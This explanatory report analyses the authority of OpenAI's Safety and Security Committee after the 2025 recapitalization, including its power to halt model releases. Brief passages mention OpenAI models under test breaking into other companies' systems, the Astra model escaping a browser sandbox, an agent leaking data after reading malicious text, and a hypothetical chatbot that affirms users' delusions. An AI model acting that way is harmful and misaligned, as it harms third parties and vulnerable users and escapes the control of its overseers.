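# The authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee after the October 2025 recapitalization

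## OpenAI's two entities and how the committee came to sit in the nonprofit

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, consists of two legal entities. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC (the company), a for-profit business that builds and sells the AI models. The Safety and Security Committee is a group of Foundation directors who oversee safety and security across both entities and can halt a model's release. This structure took effect on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalization in which holders of the old for-profit interests exchanged them for shares in a new corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan for more than a year. They agreed not to oppose it, subject to conditions, several of which concern the committee.

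A few directors of a charity have the formal power to stop a product launch at one of the most valuable private companies in the world, though how much authority they have in practice is disputed. OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, when the nonprofit's board still governed the whole enterprise. Nobody had to decide which entity the committee belonged to until OpenAI planned to give the business its own board.

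### The nonprofit and its for-profit arm

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other software developers and investors set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. A nonprofit has no stockholders and may not distribute its profits, so the founders relied on gifts. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) put the cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave computing credits and discounts.

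Gifts on that scale soon fell short. In a letter to the California attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature of OpenAI's Assets* (2025), OpenAI said that by 2018 its board saw that the cost of computing threatened the whole project. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI.

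In 2019 the board therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which took on most of the staff. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and any profit beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. OpenAI announced that the subsidiary's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's published statement of principles. It also warned investors that the mission came before profit and that they might never make a profit.

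A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of a person who manages something on behalf of others to serve their interests rather than his or her own. A corporate director's main fiduciary duties are loyalty, which means not using the position for private gain or a rival interest, and care, which means getting the relevant information and deciding with reasonable diligence. Directors of an ordinary business must be loyal to the corporation and its stockholders, while directors of a charity must be loyal to its purpose and the people it exists to help. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the charity's priorities also applied to a business with private investors. By late 2024 OpenAI saw this as a defect, because the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission.

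### The committee of May 2024 and its reconstitution in September

The board that formed the committee was largely new, because most of the directors who had dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 left when he returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee and said it had recently begun training its next frontier model (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chaired the committee. The other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman. Five senior employees also had seats: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security.

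At the start, the chief executive and people who worked for him held six of the committee's nine seats. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards. Two more directors joined during the review. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, followed on 8 August, when OpenAI (2024) still listed Altman among the members. Kolter works on the robustness of machine learning systems, and in 2023 his research team developed automated methods for bypassing language models' safeguards. He was the only director on the committee with that kind of technical background.

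OpenAI published the results of the review on 16 September 2024 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The first of five areas of recommendations was independent governance, and the board adopted it by turning the committee into an "independent Board oversight committee". Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. The list of members no longer included Altman, Taylor or any employee, though OpenAI did not comment on their departure. Altman had sat on the committee that made the recommendations, so it had in effect recommended a successor without him. The next day, Morris (2024) drew attention to his departure in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

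The committee's job also changed. Company leaders would now brief it on the safety evaluations for each major release, and it would receive regular reports on models already in use. It would also approve a new framework with success criteria for launches. The largest change was that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches and have the authority to delay one until safety concerns were resolved. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

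The September post's phrase about the full board leaves it unclear whether the committee's four directors could delay a launch that the rest of the board wanted, or whether they needed its backing. The nonprofit's board had defined the committee's authority in a written resolution a day earlier, on 15 September, and the later agreement with California refers to that resolution. In under four months, the committee had changed from an advisory panel that included the chief executive to a body of outside directors with some power over releases.

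### The plan to end nonprofit control

By then OpenAI was preparing to change the structure around the committee. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan, and OpenAI set out the plan publicly on 27 December. OpenAI again wanted to raise money, and it argued that investors at the scale it now needed wanted conventional shares. In its later letter to California, it added that many potential investors in recent rounds had declined because of the structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change in the near term.

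OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its charter. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, which in OpenAI's case is the mission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, this in practice frees directors to act for public goals even when doing so hurts sales or profits. But the statute does not rank the three interests, so a board that gave great weight to returns could still say that it had balanced them.

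Although a PBC can sit under a nonprofit, the PBC in the December plan would not have done so in any meaningful sense. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, interpreted the plan as creating a typical PBC and an entirely separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

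OpenAI did not mention the committee in its December post. But a nonprofit that no longer ran anything would have had no launches to oversee, so the committee would presumably have had to move into the company or give up its work.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no stockholders who can sue the directors or vote them out, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to enforce its purpose themselves. American states give that job to the attorney general. OpenAI's mission names "all of humanity" as the beneficiary, and Jennings represented those beneficiaries under Delaware law, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California also had a claim, since its attorney general supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets there.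 Attorneys general rarely intervene in a corporation's basic structure in this way. Jennings's spokesman told the Inquirer that such interventions usually concern the business activities of nonprofit hospitals.

OpenAI also faced pressure from outside government. Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI. A group of former OpenAI employees filed a brief supporting his case, in which they called the existing structure, with the nonprofit in control, a "fundamental safeguard". On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in.

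On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, and attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Fortune (2025) reported the announcement as a reversal after months of work on the other plan. The Delaware Department of Justice later gave the states more of the credit, writing that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta.

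OpenAI kept the rest of its plan, which was to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC and remove the cap on investors' returns. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less sense in a world with many. Ten days later, OpenAI explained in the letter to Bonta that control meant the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission.

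### The closing and the Foundation's stake

It took almost six more months to settle the details. In September 2025, Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding, dated 27 October, with the California Attorney General (California Attorney General, 2025), and the next day Jennings announced a Statement of No Objection. Bonta told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI closed the deal on 28 October. Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation and the business had become OpenAI Group PBC.

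At the closing, the Foundation held 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The more the price exceeds that mark, the more shares the Foundation gets.

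The Foundation's holdings have since grown in value on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces figures from the Foundation's first tax filing after the deal, which The New York Times obtained. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand.

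The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint the directors, not through its 26% stake, which was not the largest. The stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company's success, since its grants depend on the stake's value.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at Loyola Law School and UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Not For Private Gain (2026) called the outcome a major loss for the public compared with the structure OpenAI already had, but said the nonprofit kept its critical responsibility for safety. The two judgments are compatible because they use different baselines. The December plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit, while the final deal kept that control but gave up the cap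 on investors' profits.

### Where the committee ended up

Under both states' terms, the committee remains a committee of the Foundation, and the Delaware terms expressly bar moving it to the company. It answers to a board whose duties are to the Foundation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit, rather than to the company's board, which has duties to investors as well as to the mission.

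The two boards have different legal duties but mostly the same members. When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, as a director and committee member. He is the second committee member, after Kolter, who does not sit on the company's board, though he is a non-voting observer at the company.

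The two states' terms and Delaware corporate law divide the main powers in the following way.

| Who | Main powers |
|---|---|
| The Foundation's board | Appoints and removes the company's directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. |
| The committee | Reviews safety and security practices at both entities, approves or refuses company actions in that area, and can require safeguards up to halting a release. |
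| The committee's chair | Attends the company's board and committee meetings without a vote, and receives the information its directors receive. |
| The company's board | Directs the business. It balances investors' interests against the mission, except on safety and security, where it may consider only the mission. |
| The attorneys general | Receive advance notice of significant governance changes. California's also has regular meetings with OpenAI and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review certain major transactions. |

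## What the committee may review and approve

The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 and a later contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has published neither document. Outsiders know them mainly through paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which quotes one line of the resolution and describes the contract in one sentence.

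### The written consent of 15 September 2024

Delaware law lets a board make a decision without meeting if every director agrees in writing, which is called unanimous written consent. Altman, who was leaving the committee, was a director of the nonprofit at the time, so he must have agreed to the committee's terms.

In the quoted line, the board made the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and "its controlled affiliates", "with respect to model development and deployment". The word "including" introduces the quotation, so the consent presumably gives the committee other powers too. One of them may be the power to require safeguards, up to halting a release. OpenAI and the attorney general agreed in paragraph 11 that the committee already had that power.

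A body can oversee and review without being able to refuse anything. The committee's power to refuse must therefore come from unquoted parts of the consent, from established practice or from the contract.

### Why the committee needs a contract

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business directly, and a committee of its board could use that power. The company is now a separate corporation with its own board. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a corporation's board manages its business, or directs those who do, unless the statute or its charter provides otherwise. A board committee can exercise only the powers of the board that created it, and the Foundation's board does not manage the company.

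The Foundation appoints the company's directors through its special Class N shares, but a controlling stockholder does not run the corporation. With only the consent, the committee could examine a planned launch and object to it. If the company went ahead anyway, the Foundation's remedy would be to replace the directors, a drastic step that would probably be too slow to stop a launch planned for the following week.

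According to the memorandum, the company would sign a contract with the Foundation giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions "relating to safety and security as described above". If the company went ahead with an action the committee had refused to approve, it would breach the contract, and the Foundation could presumably ask a court to enforce it.

In February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that a contract of this kind took away too much of the board's authority under section 141(a). In that contract, the investment bank Moelis & Company had promised its founder a veto over a long list of board decisions. The legislature responded that summer with section 122(18), which allows a corporation to agree with a stockholder that it will get a particular person's or body's approval before taking specified actions. The new section seems to fit the Foundation's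 arrangement with the company because the Foundation is a stockholder, but confirming that would require reading the contract.

The word "effective" is unclear. It may mean that the committee has a veto in practice even though the contract does not call it one, for example because the company has promised to follow the committee's instructions. A requirement for prior approval would prevent the company from acting while the committee deliberates, whereas a right to object would let the company proceed until the committee finds out and intervenes. The memorandum's description could fit either arrangement.

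### The scope, phrase by phrase

Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security." The closest thing to a definition is in paragraph 8 of the memorandum, which requires company directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The parties counted "all actions and decisions of the members" of the committee as such issues. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a definition. It would help in a dispute over how the company's directors should decide a matter already before the committee. But it is circular as a guide to what the committee may take up, because it defines safety and security matters by what the committee's members do.

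Kolter interprets the words broadly. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he said the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. His examples included an AI agent that leaks data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves), and models that help people design bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. He also mentioned the effects of chatbots on users' mental health.

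In that last example, Kolter evidently treats risks to teenagers as part of the committee's work, although the memorandum covers them in a separate paragraph that does not mention the committee and could be read as leaving them to the company alone. Paul Christiano also described the committee's job broadly when he joined it, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) of its role in "overseeing risk management at OpenAI". Neither statement binds the company, but both indicate what members expect to be able to ask about.

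Under the settlement, the committee can halt individual releases, and the Delaware Department of Justice called it a "critical decision maker" on safety and security. That makes it hard to read "processes and practices" as limiting the committee to auditing OpenAI's safety system, where it could ask whether the company tests its models properly but not whether a particular model should be released.

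It is less clear how far the phrase extends beyond models. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. They appealed to the committee and two other bodies, which they described as having "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that employees' freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism. If they are right, the company's rules on such contacts are a safety practice that the committee may review. It is harder to see how the committee could approve or refuse an individual dismissal, which is only indirectly connected to developing or deploying a model.

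**"Model development and deployment."** The word "development" extends the committee's remit to the period before a product exists. The board also wrote "deployment" without adding "public" or "external". But the phrase ties the remit to models, and much of what an AI company does besides building and running models also affects safety, such as lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain (2025) describes it as regrettable that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, and the committee's remit appears to have the same gap.

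"The Corporation" in the consent is the nonprofit Foundation, and an affiliate is a business linked to it by ownership or control. The company clearly qualifies as a "controlled affiliate" despite the Foundation's minority stake, because the Foundation appoints its directors. OpenAI also describes the committee as governing the safety and security practices "of all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group". The company's subsidiaries should qualify too.

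The committee's authority does not extend to Microsoft, although Microsoft is a large stockholder and has rights to use OpenAI's technology. The committee could not order Microsoft to withdraw a product built on an OpenAI model. It would have to act earlier, when OpenAI was deciding whether to make the model available.

The approval right is to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the recapitalization. This protects the committee against a contract that implicitly reduces its powers. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already held.

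The phrase could also work against the committee, because outsiders know little about that earlier practice. If the committee had never ruled on training runs, for example, the company could argue that the approval right does not cover them. The memorandum omits the words "along with the full board" from the 2024 announcement, so the committee now has a good argument that it can act alone.

### Four test cases

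#### A public release

The committee's authority is clearest when OpenAI releases a model to the public. This is deployment under any interpretation of the word, and the memorandum expressly mentions halting the release of "models or AI systems". "AI systems" should cover a product built around a model, such as an agent that can use a web browser, even if the model is already on the market.

It is unclear how small a release must be for the company to proceed without the committee. In 2024, OpenAI promised to brief the committee on major releases, but developers also adjust models that are already in use. A modest update can change how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, which is one of the risks Kolter described. The committee could review such an update as part of the company's safety practices, but the contract determines whether the company must get approval before making it.

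#### An internal deployment

AI companies often use a new model for their own coding and research before releasing it to customers. There is a strong case that the committee may review this internal use, because OpenAI itself calls it "deployment". As Not For Private Gain noted, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, applies to models deployed internally.

The power to stop internal use of a model is less certain. The committee can require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, but a model that only employees use has arguably not been released. One could answer that "mitigation measures" is a general term and that restricting internal use is milder than blocking a launch. The company could reply that taking away a tool its engineers depend on is not milder. The argument for this power seems stronger if the committee asks for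 safeguards, such as closer monitoring or tighter access, than if it orders a complete stop.

After OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. This oversight is consistent with the committee having a right to review past events, but it does not establish that OpenAI needs the committee's approval before it begins using or testing a model internally.

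#### The start of a training run

The committee may review the safety practices around training, since training is the central part of model development. It is less clear whether starting a training run is itself an action "relating to safety and security", because a decision to use computing power on a new model looks like an ordinary business judgment, which section 141(a) leaves to the company's board.

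But under OpenAI's own policy, some training is a safety matter. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI committed in its Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model once it judged that the model had reached a critical level of capability in certain fields. In August 2026, the company paused part of the training and evaluation of its Astra model over such a concern about hacking ability, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. The decision to resume after a safety pause presumably relates to safety too.

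The published wording may best fit an arrangement in which the company chooses whether to train a model and the committee can insist on conditions, such as isolating the training environment, monitoring the model's behavior and protecting its weights. If the company cannot meet those conditions, the committee could in effect delay the run. This is an inference from general language, since neither the quoted part of the consent nor the memorandum mentions training runs.

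#### A defense contract

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. Outsiders could not tell whether the committee had reviewed or influenced the deal, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose both.

Supplying a model to a military customer is a form of deployment, so the committee could reasonably examine the safeguards. It might ask whether the customer would receive a version with fewer restrictions, whether OpenAI could still detect misuse, and who would have access to the weights. If the contract required OpenAI to release a special model, the committee's power to halt releases would probably apply to that model.

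Whether the committee may approve the contract itself is more doubtful. Many objections to military work concern what a government may use AI for, such as surveillance or targeting, even if the model works as intended. Kolter's definition of safety includes harm to people, so it might cover some of these uses. A narrower definition, limited to accidents, dangerous capabilities and the theft of models, would exclude them. The word "security" does not settle the question, because here it more naturally means protecting AI systems than protecting a country. If the committee reviewed government contracts before October 2025, that practice could settle it, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee did so.

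### What OpenAI has and has not disclosed

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to publish the consent immediately. It had consulted the company's certificate of incorporation, a public filing that contains the mission-only rule, and still concluded that the committee's powers were "under-defined or further defined in nonpublic documents".

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had delayed models. His testimony is some evidence of what the committee does, but it does not show what the company has to submit to the committee. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain cited the trial transcript and was still asking for the consent, the relevant contract language and an explanation of "safety and security". It added that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contractual right, "including whether it remains in place".

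California's attorney general should be able to answer that last point. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must promptly give his office the contract and any material amendments to it, though the public has no right to receive them.

A stock market listing could make the contract public. US securities rules generally require a company that registers shares for sale to file its material contracts, and an agreement that lets the controlling stockholder's committee block product launches would probably count as material. In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has also asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing.

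### How the authority could change

The Foundation's board wrote the consent and can replace it with a new resolution. Delaware law requires only a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting, unless the charter or bylaws require more. No stockholders could vote the change down, because OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) established the nonprofit as a non-stock corporation. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the settlement, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine therefore have enough votes to narrow the committee's authority even if the other two object, although they would have to act in the interests of the mission.

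The settlement with California makes it harder to reduce the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't make clear how much harder. In paragraph 9, the parties agreed that the committee "will have the authorities granted" in the consent of 15 September 2024. Because they identified the consent by date, the attorney general could argue that a later, weaker resolution would violate the agreement. Yet in paragraph 11 the Foundation promised advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority, which makes sense only if changes are possible. OpenAI could argue that it only has to give notice. The two paragraphs are easier to reconcile if the Foundation may add to the committee's powers or reorganize them after giving notice, but may not remove any that the committee had in 2024. If the parties disagreed, a California court would have to decide.

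Changing the contract would ordinarily require both the Foundation and the company to agree. The memorandum does not require the committee's consent, so the two boards might be able to rewrite the committee's approval right without it. The attorney general must receive material amendments "promptly", which suggests he may see them only after the parties have signed. But the separate duty to give advance notice would also apply to any amendment that materially changed the committee's authority.

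It is also unclear whether the company could end the approval-right contract without the Foundation's consent. The memorandum provides for a support agreement, under which the company supplies the Foundation with staff and technology, and specifies that nobody can end that agreement without the Foundation's written consent. It includes no such protection for the approval-right contract, although the contract itself may. If it does not, the company might be able to withdraw under whatever termination terms the contract has, but it would then have to explain to the attorney general how the committee still had the promised right.

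The committee could also lose its authority over the company if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, because the company might then no longer be a "controlled affiliate" under the consent. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, for which the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice.

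The committee's authority could shrink without any amendment to the consent or the contract. If company executives classified fewer decisions as safety and security matters, they would bring fewer to the committee. This probably would not count as a "material change" requiring notice to the attorney general. The committee would have to notice the missing decisions and demand to see them.

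## The power to halt a release

In paragraph 11 of the memorandum, OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed that the committee already had, and would keep, its strongest power, which is to order steps that lower a model's risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". These steps, which they call "mitigation measures", could include filtering a model's answers or limiting who may use it. Not For Private Gain identifies paragraph 9 of the Delaware statement as the counterpart and cites both paragraphs for this power.

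The committee may use this power even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's policy calls for extra safeguards. Without this clause, the company could have answered a refusal by showing that the model complied with the policy. The parties introduced the clause with "for the avoidance of doubt", a phrase lawyers use when they believe a power already exists and want to rule out an argument against it.

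The parties set no test for when the committee can halt a release. It does not have to find a particular level of danger, give written reasons or lift a halt after a fixed time. But its members are directors of a charity, so they would have to be able to justify a halt by the charity's mission.

OpenAI had earlier described a slightly weaker power. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could "delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". That wording implies that the company can eventually resolve the concerns, whereas a power to halt also covers a model that nobody knows how to make safe. However, the update left out the full board, which OpenAI had named alongside the committee five months before, so the committee may have been able to act alone well before the recapitalization.

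### From capability tests to the committee

The committee reviews a release at the end of a procedure that OpenAI runs under its *Preparedness Framework*. The policy covers dangerous capabilities in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve AI. Each field has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

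According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Company staff first test the model for such capabilities and write up the results. If the model needs safeguards, they write a separate report describing the safeguards and the evidence that they work. Responsibility for this work came into dispute in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW, a technology news site. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*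 (2026), the company said that its research leaders for the three fields all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. Specialists may work more closely with the models under that arrangement, but the committee can no longer be sure that one team has assessed all the risks together.

The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. According to OpenAI's latest update to the framework, in April 2025, the group reviews both reports, estimates the risk that remains after the safeguards and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

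But the group only advises. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, so the executives responsible for the company's revenue can also overrule its safety experts. The framework gives the committee "oversight of these decisions". The committee's members are the first people in the sequence who do not work for the company, and the first who could overrule its management.

Kolter has referred to a "final review" by the committee, which suggests that it reviews a model shortly before launch. By then the company may have promised the model to customers, booked computing power for it and briefed journalists, so a refusal would be more disruptive than one a month earlier. The committee could reduce this problem by following a risky model from the start of testing, which the published terms do not prevent.

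In 2024, OpenAI promised to set success criteria for model launches, which the committee was also to approve before any particular model came up for review. Under that plan, the committee can still refuse a model that meets the criteria. OpenAI has not made clear whether the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was meant to provide those criteria.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI builds Heron, a voice companion that remembers its conversations with a user for months. Staff test Heron and find it below the High threshold in all three fields. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release without special safeguards, and management agrees. The Preparedness Framework requires no further steps, and the company sets a launch date of 1 March.

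In mid-February the committee asks how Heron behaves over several weeks with a lonely or delusional user. The company has no figures because it has only tested short conversations. The committee can't finish its review without an answer, so a request for data can push back a launch even though nobody has ordered a delay.

Ten days later the company reports on tests with simulated users. In long conversations Heron agreed with users' delusions 12% of the time, compared with 3% for the product it would replace. The committee now **requires a safeguard** that stops Heron from drawing on its memory when a conversation shows signs of a mental health crisis. If the engineers could build this in a few days, Heron would still launch on 1 March.

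The engineers need six weeks, so the committee **delays** the release until a new test shows that Heron does no worse than the older product. The company knows this condition and can launch once Heron meets it.

The new test gives a figure of 10%. The training that makes Heron warm and agreeable also makes it agree with delusions, and the engineers can't separate the two. The committee decides that OpenAI should not release Heron in any form the committee has seen, and halts the release. The company can abandon the product or come back with a substantially different one, but it has no list of fixes that would entitle it to launch.

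Management could not have ended the argument by pointing out that Heron had passed its tests, because the memorandum ruled out that reply. The danger in the example is plausible. In its report on Kolter's role, the Associated Press gave a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example of something the committee could stop.

A dispute could also arise over a model that does reach a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group might find the safeguards for a High model sufficient, and the committee might disagree. This would be harder for the committee than the Heron case, in which it noticed a risk that the framework did not measure. It would have to tell specialists who had worked on the problem for weeks that they had misjudged their own evidence, and its part-time directors would probably need outside advice first.

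### What a refusal cannot do

The committee can block a model release that the company proposes, but it cannot order the company to start a research project, hire more safety staff or reserve computing power for alignment. If it thought OpenAI had been wrong to divide up its risk assessment work, it could not rebuild the old team. It also could not have the Foundation do the research. Not For Private Gain quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, as testifying in May 2026 that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety".

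The committee can influence spending indirectly by attaching conditions to a launch, because some safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models in training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. If the committee made comparable monitoring a condition of release, it would in effect be setting part of the company's budget. This influence depends on the company wanting to launch something, and it is weakest for research that would be useful only several models later.

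Refusing a release also does not prevent harm that a model causes before release, such as when OpenAI models still being tested attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. And it may come too late for a model already on the market. The committee could probably require the company to withdraw or restrict such a model, since "mitigation measures" is a broad term. But if OpenAI had published the model's weights, neither the company nor the committee could recall other people's copies.

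Halting a release at OpenAI doesn't stop its competitors from releasing a similar model. A committee member could reasonably count this against a long delay, since OpenAI's mission concerns the effect of AGI on humanity and not only OpenAI's part in it. But the same argument applies to almost any model, and the power to halt releases would be worthless if the committee always accepted it.

### The committee's record of delays

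For more than a year after the committee was formed, outsiders had no evidence that it had ever used its authority. In a November 2025 Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had put certain safeguards in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever done this, citing the confidentiality of its work.

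Kolter gave more detail when he testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial on 12 May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

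The informal delays may be more telling. OpenAI apparently waited many times to answer the committee's questions before launching, which suggests that it treats the committee's review as a step it has to complete.

The two formal delays are harder to interpret. Kolter said the committee "requested" them, although the memorandum lets it "require" measures. The wording may only be politeness, since directors who can give orders often phrase them as requests. But the company did not push back, so nobody has yet tested what happens if it refuses. Its managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays they were willing to grant.

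OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The details would help to decide between these explanations. Holding back a flagship model for two months while a competitor launched its own would be strong evidence of authority, but a three-day delay to a minor update would be weak evidence.

The committee had held the power to delay releases since September 2024, so both formal requests could have come before the recapitalization, when the nonprofit's board still ran the business directly. If so, there is no public example of the committee formally delaying a model of the new company. Not For Private Gain nonetheless rates OpenAI as compliant with this part of the settlement, based on the testimony. That seems fair, since the commitment is that the committee should have the power, but the testimony is weaker evidence that the power works as well as it did before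 October 2025. In the testimony that the group quotes, Kolter spoke only of delays, so there is no known case of the committee stopping a release permanently.

### The release of Astra

The most important release decision since the recapitalization concerned GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any field. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that rating for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. It told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards and would expand testing before any release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

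OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

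In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It considered whether criminals could use Astra to cause such harm, and whether the model could cause it by taking actions that nobody had authorized.

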